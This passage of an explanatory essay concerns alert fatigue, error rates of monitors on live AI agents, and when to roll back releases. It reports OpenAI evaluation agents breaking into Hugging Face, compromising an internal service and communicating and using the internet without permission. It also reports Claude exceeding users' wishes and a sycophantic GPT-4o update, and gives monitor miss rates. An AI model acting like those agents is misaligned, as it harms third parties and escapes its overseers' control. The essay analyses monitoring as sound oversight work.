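The pattern counts against simple fatigue, but it is weaker evidence of good supervision than it first appears. Interruptions would rise even if users' attention stayed the same, because a user who has turned off the prompts can stop a command only by interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they came to know it. Those who reach 750 sessions are also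 the users who liked the product enough to continue, and they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

The rate of interruptions also doesn't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. A user might often stop the agent to correct its style and still miss a command that deletes a database. Researchers could test this by repeating the tester experiment with experienced users who have turned off the prompts, and counting how often they stop a dangerous action in time.

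### Error rates of monitors on live agents

All of this concerns developers supervising their own coding agents. The retailer's engineers instead watch an agent that serves other people, and they learn about its failures from dashboards. The idea that such a team will gradually mute its agent alerts rests on analogy with hospitals and software operations. Developers have published some error rates for monitors on live agents, which can be used to estimate how noisy the alerts would be.

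Auto mode is a monitor of this kind. Its fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons more carefully about the same evidence. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last column shows what precision would be if one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

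| | False-positive rate | Dangerous actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, roughly five in six blocks would be mistaken at this base rate. If each block paged a person, auto mode would be about as noisy as the hospital monitors.

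Most of auto mode's blocks never reach a person. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, so a false positive leads to one retry. Auto mode returns the decision to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This works because the agent can easily recover from a false alarm, which would not be true if the alert suspended refunds for every customer.

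Counts of blocks are hard to interpret unless someone checks how many were correct. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False positives alone could produce that figure, because at a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

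*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alert was false. The first version was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions while trying to keep the safeguards just as strong.

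This tuning looks much like the retailer's raised threshold, but OpenAI had a way to check for lost recall. Before restoring access to the model, it recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and confirmed that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only low-severity cases. Repeating the test after each adjustment would show whether the quieter monitor still catches that misbehavior, although a small set would reveal only a large loss.

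### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026 show another way a team can overlook a true alert. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes the history of its own alerts.

| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
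| **27 June** | Suspicious network activity in the research environment | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| **5 July** | An internal service had failed under heavy agent activity | Responders found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline and revoked their credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| **19 July** | Unusual account activity | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

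Nobody muted or ignored these alerts, and the report does not attribute the delay to alarm fatigue. The alert on 27 June was true, and the responders found its source but judged that the run could continue. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to attack things, so the activity may have looked like the legitimate behavior that security analysts learn to dismiss, though the report does not give this as the reason.

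The findings also failed to reach the people who could have connected them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission a month before the June alert. The responders found the same message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the importance of the agents' messages. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Judging whether the June decision was reasonable at the time would also require knowing how many similar alerts had come from evaluations that turned out to be harmless.

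OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning and actions and pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. If this rule had applied to the 27 June alert, identifying the source would not have been enough to let the run continue, because the reported activity was real.

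OpenAI says that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is evidence of recall in one known case, but how well the rule works in practice will depend on how often the system pages people about harmless runs. If false alarms come several times a night, the 30-minute investigation could become as perfunctory as the retailer's acknowledgements at 2 a.m. OpenAI is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically when the people it pages do not respond. With that feature, an ignored false alarm would stop a sound evaluation.

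## What a needless rollback costs

Stopping a sound evaluation by mistake would waste some of OpenAI's computing time and a few days of work. Reversing a sound release of a customer-facing agent does more harm because customers are already using it. Few companies have published their losses from such a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from related events, such as failed conversations, justified rollbacks, and a model that OpenAI withdrew although no alert had fired.

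### Customers who lose the version they use

A customer may notice a rollback that happens in the middle of a task. Suppose a customer has sent the retailer's agent a photo of a torn coat, and the new version has accepted it and is about to pay the refund. After the rollback, the old version, which has no instructions about photos, asks her to start again and describe the damage. Customers who have used the new version for weeks also can no longer use what they learned about working with it.

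The best-documented case of users losing a familiar version came from a product launch. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default for most users, from ChatGPT. It did this partly to spare users from choosing among models with confusing names, not in response to a false alarm, and it moved them to a newer model. But to users it resembled a needless rollback, because they suddenly lost a version that worked for them. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) quoted release notes under which old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. OpenAI gave consumers no notice period, although software developers could still use the old model through its programming interface.

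Users protested, and within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman planned to watch its usage before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

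*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that carried the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others had spent months learning how to prompt the model effectively, a skill that became much less useful when they lost access to it.

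These are shares of posts by people who had joined a protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four per account on average, so they can't show what share of ChatGPT's users had trouble with the change. People may also exaggerate their distress in public. A user's distress at losing a version doesn't prove that keeping it would have been better for them. OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

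*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that 78.4% of the Japanese posts in its sample expressed attachment to the model, compared with 38.2% of the English ones. The study recommends gradual rollouts, announced retirement dates and a short period in which both versions remain available. An automated trigger allows none of these because it is supposed to act within minutes.

Most needless rollbacks should disturb users less than the loss of GPT-4o did in August 2025. They return users to a version they used recently, and a rollback during a canary affects only a small group. The disruption grows the longer a version has been live, so a needless rollback six weeks after a full release would be closer to the GPT-4o case.

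### Handoffs, lost improvements and investigations

When an agent stops working, people have to take over its tasks. Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses, asked decision-makers at large companies for the most significant effect of a failed conversation with an AI agent. In Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026), 35% named a sharp increase in the load on human support staff and 34% named damage to reputation. Another 18% chose poor satisfaction scores, 9% chose lost revenue, and 4% chose delays to new products or features.

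The question concerned conversations that fail for technical reasons, such as a slow reply or wrong information, so the answers don't measure the cost of rollbacks. They are also opinions about which effect is largest and don't include amounts of money. A shutdown can also create much more work for staff than a rollback. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, and the old version hands 10% of them to staff while the new one hands over 8%. Shutting the agent down would send staff 9,200 more conversations a day, whereas returning to the old version would send them only 200 more. A team with a good old version to return to can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a team that can only switch the agent off.

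A rollback also removes every improvement in the release, including those unrelated to the alert. OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was justified, but it had this effect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. When the combined changes made the model behave badly, OpenAI returned users to the earlier version, which had none of them.

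If the lost change fixed a fault, the rollback brings the fault back. At the retailer, a release might fix an old error that occasionally pays a refund twice. If a false alarm about response times led to a rollback, the double payments would resume, and the engineers might not notice because they would be looking into response times.

Investigating a rollback takes engineers' time. Sinch points out that after an agent is withdrawn, its team must diagnose the problem, rebuild the agent, test it again and redeploy it while other work waits. Sinch doesn't say how many hours this takes. It reports that 84% of engineering teams spend at least half their time building safety controls, but they do that work whether or not an agent is rolled back.

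An investigation may take longer after a needless rollback than after a justified one. Engineers can stop looking when they find a real fault, but if there is none, they have to decide when they have looked enough. They will also find plenty of odd-looking conversations to follow up, because an agent's behavior ordinarily varies between runs.

### When the old version no longer fits

A rollback can leave the old version running on data it has never handled, because the new version may have changed what is stored. Engineers choose a rollback because the old version worked yesterday, but it worked on yesterday's data. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) gives the example of a Google-style service whose new release adds a column to a database. If engineers then return to the old program, it runs on a database layout that nobody tested it with.

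*You can't have a rollback button* gives a smaller example in code. A new version writes a letter into a cache, a temporary store of recent results, where both it and the old version expect a number. The new version crashes when it reads the entry. The engineers restore the old version, which reads the same entry and crashes too. The rollback does no extra damage here, but it doesn't help.

A rollback on Optimizely's commerce platform restores the program code but leaves the database, its layout and the site's configuration unchanged. The company advises against rollbacks for minor faults that don't affect revenue. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests between applications and language models, tells operators to back up the database before any rollback.

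An agent with a memory has more ways to leave such traces. Suppose the new version of the retailer's agent marks a customer's file "refund approved" after paying the refund, while the old version used the same words for a refund that was awaiting payment. After a rollback, the old version would read the new version's notes and pay those customers again. No error would appear, because each payment would go through normally.

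Something similar happened at Knight Capital, an American stock broker, on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled its case against the firm. To prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to market. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order, that had years earlier switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

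According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Seven handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out for trading. Power Peg had once stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not test the function again. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

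In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flagged orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which, in the SEC's words, "worsened the problem". In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

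The fault at Knight was real, but the rollback removed new code from the seven servers where it was not causing the harm. The SEC did not calculate how much of the loss came from the rollback, and the eighth server had already been losing money before it. Still, the case shows that rolling back can be worse than doing nothing. The old code had been harmless the week before because no orders carried the flag, and it became dangerous once orders did.

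Knight needed a way to stop sending orders altogether. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 e-mails naming the disabled Power Peg function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

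Teams can make rollbacks safer. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that adds no features but can read both the old and the new database layout. Engineers then change the layout, and only afterwards release the new features. If those fail, they can return to the intermediate version, which works with the new layout. Hilton also suggests that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so deliberately, while the current release is healthy. This rollback isn't needed to fix anything, but it reveals broken tools and incompatible versions while the team can simply return to the current release.

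### When a rollback is worth the risk

A team can weigh these costs against the harm of leaving a faulty version live. Let *p* be the probability that the new version has a real fault, *R* the cost of a needless rollback, and *L* the net loss that a justified rollback avoids, after subtracting what the rollback itself costs. A rollback gains *L* if the fault is real and loses *R* if it is not. On average it is worthwhile when

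*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

This is the earlier rule for answering alerts in another form. If a rollback costs *R* whether or not it is justified, a justified rollback prevents a loss of *R* + *L*, which leaves *L* after subtracting the rollback's cost. The rule therefore still divides the cost of acting by the loss that acting prevents.

To see what *R* might include, suppose the retailer rolls back a sound release that had reached all its customers and restores it five days later. All the sums are illustrative.

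| Cost | Assumption | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Interrupted conversations** | 200 customers receive a $10 credit | $2,000 |
| **Extra handoffs to staff** | 200 a day for five days, at $6 each | $6,000 |
| **Delayed improvement** | $1,600 a day in lost sales for five days | $8,000 |
| **Investigation** | 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 |
| **Total (*R*)** | | **$20,000** |

If a justified rollback avoids a net loss of $180,000, the threshold is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. The retailer's alert has a precision of 28%, well above that threshold. Each automatic rollback would save $36,000 on average (0.28 × $180,000 − 0.72 × $20,000), even though nearly three in four would be needless. A high share of needless rollbacks therefore doesn't prove that a trigger is badly set.

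Much of *R* depends on how long the sound version stays out of use. If the retailer restored it after one day, the cost of handoffs and lost sales would fall to $2,800, which would lower *R* to $8,800 and the threshold to just under 5%.

The table leaves out the effect on the engineers, who may trust the trigger less after it reverses good work. Suppose each needless rollback creates a one-in-three chance that they will override the trigger the next time it is right. That adds a third of $180,000, or $60,000, to *R*, bringing it to $80,000 and raising the threshold to 31%. The trigger, still at 28% precision, now loses $7,200 on average each time it acts, so the retailer should not let it act alone.

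With these figures, the answer changes when *R* passes about $70,000, so it depends on whether the lost confidence is worth more or less than $50,000. Nobody has measured that for a team running agents. A retailer that leaves the cost out because it is hard to estimate is in effect guessing that it is zero.

A rollback can itself cause damage, whether it is justified or needless, so this risk raises the threshold in two ways. A 1% chance of $5 million in damage adds $50,000 to *R* and subtracts $50,000 from *L*. Without any loss of confidence, the threshold would then be 70,000 / 200,000, or 35%. A small chance of a Knight-like accident can matter more than all the everyday costs in the table.

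The rule also assumes that *p* describes the specific alert being considered. The 28% is an average over all the retailer's alerts, but a jump in failed refund calls may be much stronger evidence than a small dip in a judge's score. If the alert also fires during outages elsewhere, *p* will be lower than the alert's precision.

### The cost of waiting

Engineers can also leave the new version live while they investigate. Suppose the $180,000 builds up at $10,000 an hour over 18 hours, and an hour's work would settle whether the fault is real. If the version has a 28% chance of being harmful, waiting that hour costs $2,800 on average. It also saves $14,400 on average by avoiding a needless $20,000 rollback in the 72% of cases where the version is sound, so investigating first is clearly better.

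If the same loss built up in three hours, at $60,000 an hour, waiting would cost $16,800 on average and an immediate rollback would be slightly better. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during its incident, so it needed to stop the system before looking for the cause. The calculation also depends on the investigation giving a clear answer within the hour. If a fault appears in only some of an agent's runs, engineers may still be uncertain after an hour.

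OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of the harm that acting late can do. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

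| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Thursday 24 April** | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| **Friday 25 April** | The update reaches all users |
| **Sunday 27 April** | After two days of monitoring, the problem is clear; late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| **Monday 28 April** | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

An automated trigger tied to the comparison test would probably never have fired. The test counted signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new version was likely to score well on the test because of the behavior that made it harmful.

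The rule above implies that a company with hundreds of millions of users should act on fairly weak evidence of a harmful change, because *L* is large compared with the harm from postponing an update. The testers' doubts might have been enough, depending on how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not published how often testers found one slightly off. If they did so every time, their doubts were little evidence of a harmful change.

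OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioral concerns even when the comparison tests look good. That should catch more harmful updates, but it will also hold back some sound ones.

Changing the instructions, as OpenAI did on Sunday night, is an option between waiting and rolling back. OpenAI says the change quickly reduced much of the harm. That made it less harmful to spend the next day on a careful rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Hilton warns that hurried repairs to a faulty release often fail or make things worse, so a quick patch is safest as a stopgap during a rollback, which is how OpenAI used it.

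### What Sinch's survey counted

The cost of needless rollbacks also depends on how many there are. The most widely quoted figure on agent rollbacks comes from the survey mentioned above. Sinch (2026) announced on 13 May that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a deployed customer-facing AI agent. The share was 81% among enterprises with fully mature guardrails.

The survey covered 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel recruited them, and all held roles from director upwards at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey left out organizations with no plans to use AI in customer communications. The 74% applies only to the 62% of the sample that already had an agent in production. That is about 46% of everyone surveyed, well below the "74% of enterprises"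 in the announcement.

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the wording and results of a question about whether respondents' organizations had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| **Yes, because of leaked personal or other data** | 30.7% |
| **Yes, because of invented answers or risk to the brand** | 20.8% |
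| **Yes, because of a lack of auditability** | 16.8% |
| **Yes, for another governance reason** | 5.9% |
| **No** | 22.8% |
| **Don't know** | 3.0% |

These answers can't show how many rollbacks were needless. The question assumes a failure, and no answer describes a rollback that turned out to be a mistake. A company that withdrew a sound agent after a false report of leaked data could answer "no", or choose the data leak answer because that was the reason at the time. The word "ever" also means an organization with one rollback counts the same as one with fifty, and the question combines reversals with complete shutdowns.

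The answer about auditability is the closest to describing a needless rollback. Sinch describes it as an inability to diagnose what went wrong, and gives the share as 16% in its text. It also writes that 16% of rollbacks can't be fully diagnosed, but the percentages in the table include organizations that answered "no", so the figure is a share of organizations, not of rollbacks. It comes to about 22% of the organizations that had withdrawn an agent. If a team can't find out what went wrong, it can't rule out that nothing did, so some of these rollbacks may have been needless. Some of the rollbacks for which respondents gave a definite cause may have been needless too.

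Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, which lets well-governed organizations see failures that others miss. Its chief product officer said higher rollback rates reflect "better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". This is plausible, since a company that never checks its agent's answers has little reason to withdraw the agent.

But more monitoring also produces more false alarms. If any of the 20 independent checks described earlier could trigger a rollback, a company would have an 87% chance of at least one needless rollback in its first ten healthy releases. False alarms alone could produce a figure as high as 81%, but only if Sinch's respondents mistook them for governance failures.

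Both readings could be true, because the same monitoring can find more real faults and raise more false alarms. Organizations with mature guardrails may instead have run more agents, or run them for longer. If rollbacks happen at a constant rate, about a quarter more total agent running time would raise the share of organizations with at least one rollback from 74% to 81%. Some organizations may also have built their guardrails because of an earlier rollback. To separate these explanations, Sinch would have to ask how many releases each organization had made, how many it had rolled back, and in how many of those cases engineers later confirmed a fault.

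In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), technical leaders were also more likely than business leaders to report a rollback (77% versus 69%). That gap is larger than the one between the average and the organizations with mature guardrails.

Sinch, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in how readers interpret it. The company concludes that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, is the best predictor of success with AI agents. It also reports that 91% of enterprises that had withdrawn an agent had looked or were looking for a new communications provider. The first claim is based on a correlation between satisfaction with infrastructure and respondents' confidence in their deployments. Yet 75% of confident respondents had withdrawn an agent, so confidence gives little protection against withdrawals.

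Sinch's newsletter *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* argues that organizations without any rollbacks are probably failing just as often and haven't noticed. Some surely are. But if many rollbacks are a sign of good detection and none is a sign of missed failures, no rollback rate could be evidence that an agent works well. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* instead describes the 74% as a high rate of failure, which would be true only if most of the rollbacks were justified.

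### Why needless rollbacks go uncounted

A company usually finds out when it has failed to roll back a faulty version, because the version stays live and customers complain. A needless rollback is harder to detect, because nobody sees how the withdrawn version would have performed. In the records, an agent that would have served customers well for months looks the same as one that would have cost the company a lot of money.

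A recovery after a rollback can mislead engineers even when no outage happened to end at the same time. A trigger fires when a measure is unusually bad, and if that was due to chance, the measure will probably be better an hour later whatever the engineers do. If the retailer's trigger had rolled back all 68 releases flagged in the earlier example, the records would show a bad reading, a rollback and a recovery in nearly every case, even though only 19 of the releases were harmful.

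Good engineering habits add to the problem. Hilton describes a rule at Google that a team should roll back first and investigate second whenever it finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release. Nobody will question the rollback as long as the record describes the problem the team saw. The rule encourages engineers to act quickly without fear of blame, and it makes sense under the conditions Hilton gives, which are that a rollback is easy and low-risk. But the record then contains the symptom that prompted the rollback, which may not be the cause.

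Once the service has recovered, a team has little reason to prove that its rollback was unnecessary. Engineers usually fix something before they release again, even if they only reword a prompt. When the next version works, they are likely to credit the fix, although the version they rolled back might have worked just as well.

Replaying recorded conversations through the withdrawn version can partly show whether it was faulty. This works better for single steps, such as whether the agent passes the right order number to the refund tool, than for whole conversations. Customers would have replied differently to different answers, and conditions at the time, such as an outage or a holiday rush, are hard to recreate. Releasing the unchanged version again to a small group is a more direct test, but it exposes those customers to any fault.

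This one-sided evidence can gradually push a team toward more sensitive triggers. Each missed fault leads to complaints, a review and perhaps a tighter threshold, while needless rollbacks seldom give the team a reason to loosen one. A team estimating *p* from its own history must also allow for how it chose which rollbacks to investigate. It is likely to have chosen those with the most alarming symptoms, so a larger share of them were probably justified than of the rest.

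## How an automatic stop loses and regains engineers' trust

Engineers remember some needless rollbacks, even if nobody counts them, and may override the trigger next time. Microsoft faced this problem with Gandalf, a system that monitors new releases on its cloud computing service, Azure, and stops those that seem harmful. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system after more than 18 months of use. Although the system monitored ordinary software, not AI agents, the paper gives detailed figures on its errors and explains how engineers reacted to its decisions.

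### Blame for the wrong release

Azure's teams made more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) received more than one on the same day. Servers also failed constantly for unrelated reasons, such as faulty hardware and brief network problems. Some failures would therefore follow almost any release, and a monitor that evaluated each release separately could easily attribute those failures to the release by mistake.

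In one case, software containers failed on more than 200 clusters after an update to the servers' operating system, but they had been failing before the update too, because of a defect in the firmware (the software built into the hardware). Customers also created more virtual machines on weekdays, so a release on a Monday could look worse than the same release on a Saturday.

Before Gandalf, each part of Azure had its own monitor. These monitors were sometimes noisy and sometimes missed important failures, so release managers had to e-mail other teams many times to find out whether an alert mattered. According to Li and colleagues, developers who waste time investigating a wrongly blamed release stop trusting the monitor's later decisions.

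### How Gandalf chose a release to blame

Gandalf grouped error messages with similar text so that it could count each type of fault separately. For each type, it forecast the number of faults per hour from the previous 30 days, using a standard method that allows for trends and regular cycles. It treated a count as abnormal only if the count was more than four standard deviations from the forecast. There were more than 2,000 types of fault, too many for engineers to set all the thresholds by hand.

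Gandalf then looked for updates that might have caused the abnormal faults. Each fault counted as a vote against every update that the same server had received shortly before. It also counted as a veto, which cleared an update of suspicion, if the server received the update within 72 hours after the fault, since an update can't cause a fault that came first. Gandalf added up the votes and vetoes from all servers and gave each update a score:

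score = Σ *wᵢ* × log((*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

Here *B* is the number of vetoes, and *Pᵢ* is the number of votes from faults that appeared within 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole period since the update. The weights *wᵢ* for these four windows were 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults that appeared soon after an update counted most. A window added to the score only if it had more votes than vetoes.

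Suppose 40 servers develop a fault within an hour of receiving update A, two days after they received update B. The votes against A count in all four time windows, for a total weight of 15. The votes against B count in only the two longest, for a total weight of 3, so A's score is five times B's. But if 19 servers had already shown the same fault in the three days before they received A, the ratio inside the logarithm would drop from 41 to 1.1, and A's score would fall by 97%.

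Teams often released several updates at about the same time but to different servers. Gandalf therefore also calculated the share of faulty servers that had received each update during its rollout, which the paper calls spatial correlation. It ruled out any update whose share was below 80%. If only 60 of 100 faulty servers had received an update, something else must have caused at least 40 of the failures. Gandalf then attributed the fault to the highest-scoring update that remained.

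The score also shrank as a release aged, to a fifth of its value after 90 days. This time decay was necessary because the same error can have different causes. Suppose a bad release causes connection timeouts, and its developers fix it. If a release of another component causes timeouts a few weeks later, a monitor without time decay might attribute them to the old release and let the new one continue.

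Finally, a classifier decided whether the harm was serious enough to stop the blamed release. It compared the number of clusters, servers and customers affected with past cases that the teams had labeled, and returned "go" or "no-go". After a no-go, Azure's deployment system stopped the release, and the team responsible for the release received a ticket with the evidence.

Gandalf ran a quick analysis every five minutes, covering the hour before and after each update, and a more thorough one every hour, covering 30 days. The longer period was needed to detect delayed faults, such as the crashes that began 24 hours after one update to Azure's network software.

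A release that Gandalf stopped could have triggered a failure without being its root cause. In one French region, Gandalf stopped a release of the service that manages disks. The failures came from a compatibility bug in another component, which had done no harm until the new version of the disk service was deployed. Stopping the release limited the damage to three customer subscriptions, but engineers who looked only at the disk service's code would not have found the bug.

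### What each step added to precision

Li and colleagues tested the steps on Azure's releases from January to November 2018.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Time decay removed** | Fell by 58.8% | Fell by 12.7% |
| **Vetoes removed** | Fell by 8.7% | Did not change |
| **Extra weight for recent updates removed** | Fell (no figure) | Did not change |
| **Spatial correlation added** | Rose by 77% | Rose (no figure) |

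The paper doesn't make clear whether these are relative changes or percentage points. This hardly matters for time decay. If the complete system had a precision of about 92%, removing time decay would lower it to 34% or 38%, so in either case more than 60% of its stops would affect releases that weren't at fault. The difference is large for spatial correlation, because precision without it could have been 15% or 52%.

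In Gandalf, vetoes and the extra weight for recent updates improved precision only slightly unless combined with spatial correlation and time decay. A team that only compares faults before and after each release, which is the simplest step, should therefore expect much lower precision than Gandalf's.

### Checking the results

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in data-plane releases, which update the software on the servers that run customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, which implies about 13 false stops. They also report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf could have missed releases that caused smaller problems without lowering that figure.

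The control plane consists of the services that handle requests to create, change and delete those machines. The paper gives enough numbers here to reconstruct all four outcomes for about 1,200 deployments, each covering one region.

| | Harmful | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | 37 | 2 |
| **Approved** | 2 | About 1,160 |

Gandalf's precision was 94.9% (37 out of 39), as the paper reports. It caught 37 of the 39 harmful deployments, so its recall by the usual definition was also 94.9%. But the paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which matches the share of all 1,200 deployments that did not involve a miss. A monitor that approved everything would have scored about 97% on that measure. With only 39 harmful deployments, the true recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 83% to 99%.

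These results are still very good, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. If Gandalf had the same 5% false-positive rate as the retailer's alert, it would have stopped about 58 sound deployments, and its precision would have been 39%.

In one case, a faulty update to a program deleted an important folder without causing any immediate failure. Faults appeared when a later update to the guest operating system touched that folder, and Gandalf wrongly identified the later update as the cause. One of the two misses occurred because the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component produced only generic timeout errors, which gave little information about their cause.

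The figures also depend on how accurately engineers recognized false stops. If a team dismisses a correct stop and nobody looks further, the record may show a false alarm. This nearly happened with a release of Azure's Compute Resource Provider.

### A correct stop that a team dismissed

The Compute Resource Provider handles customers' requests for virtual machines. When its team released an update to the canary regions, failures appeared in a different component, the Fabric Controller, and Gandalf issued a no-go decision. Based on past experience, the team said the failures were unrelated to its update. The release manager asked to bypass the decision, and the release continued.

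At the next stage, a set of pilot regions, Gandalf issued another no-go for the same reason. This time the team investigated more thoroughly and confirmed that its update had caused the failures. The team had already deployed a fix when customers there reported related problems. The override had let the fault reach some customers, but not Azure's main production regions.

The team's judgment was understandable, since most faults in other components probably had nothing to do with its releases. Li and colleagues note that release managers tended to ignore such faults. But a team can't learn much from past experience about a kind of failure that its new code has just introduced.

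An override cancels the benefit of detecting a fault. If engineers override a share *o* of the correct stops, the share of harmful releases that a trigger actually stops is

recall × (1 − *o*)

A trigger with perfect recall that engineers override 30% of the time therefore stops 70% of harmful releases, while one with 90% recall that they override 10% of the time stops 81%. Making a trigger more sensitive can let more harmful releases through if the extra false alarms lead to more overrides. The same loss of confidence could make the retailer's profitable rollback rule lose money.

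Overrides do no harm if engineers can tell which stops are false. In the retailer's example, 19 of 68 alerts are correct. If engineers overrode 30% of the alerts at random, they would spare about 15 sound releases and let through about six harmful ones. Overriding the same number of alerts, but only false ones, would spare about 20 sound releases without letting any harmful ones through. Li and colleagues don't report how often engineers overrode Gandalf or how often those overrides were right.

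Checking again at each stage also limits the damage. If engineers had an independent 30% chance of overriding each correct stop, a fault that triggered stops at two stages would get past both 9% of the time. In practice, a team that has dismissed a failure once may well dismiss it again for the same reason. In the Azure case, though, the repetition was new evidence, because the same failures had followed the same update in different regions.

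### What made engineers trust Gandalf

Experienced engineers were sceptical of Gandalf at first but, according to Li and colleagues, began to trust it when it found complex failures that experts had missed. Many teams eventually required Gandalf's approval before a release could move to another region. This account comes mostly from Microsoft's own staff, and a requirement can make engineers comply even if they don't trust the system.

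The paper attributes much of the change to the evidence shown to engineers. Each no-go came with a ranked list of faults, where they occurred, a comparison of the periods before and after the update, and the number of servers and customers affected. Engineers could open each group of faults and read the original error messages instead of writing their own database queries. Li and colleagues believe that release managers would have been reluctant to adopt a system that didn't explain its decisions, however accurate it was. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could easily check an alarm rarely ignored it.

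Teams could also choose the balance between precision and recall. Those with few engineers often wanted only true alerts, while those running critical services insisted on catching every real fault. When Azure had to protect millions of servers against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, its engineers set Gandalf for very high recall because a bad update could have affected millions of customers and Azure had enough staff to investigate every false alarm.

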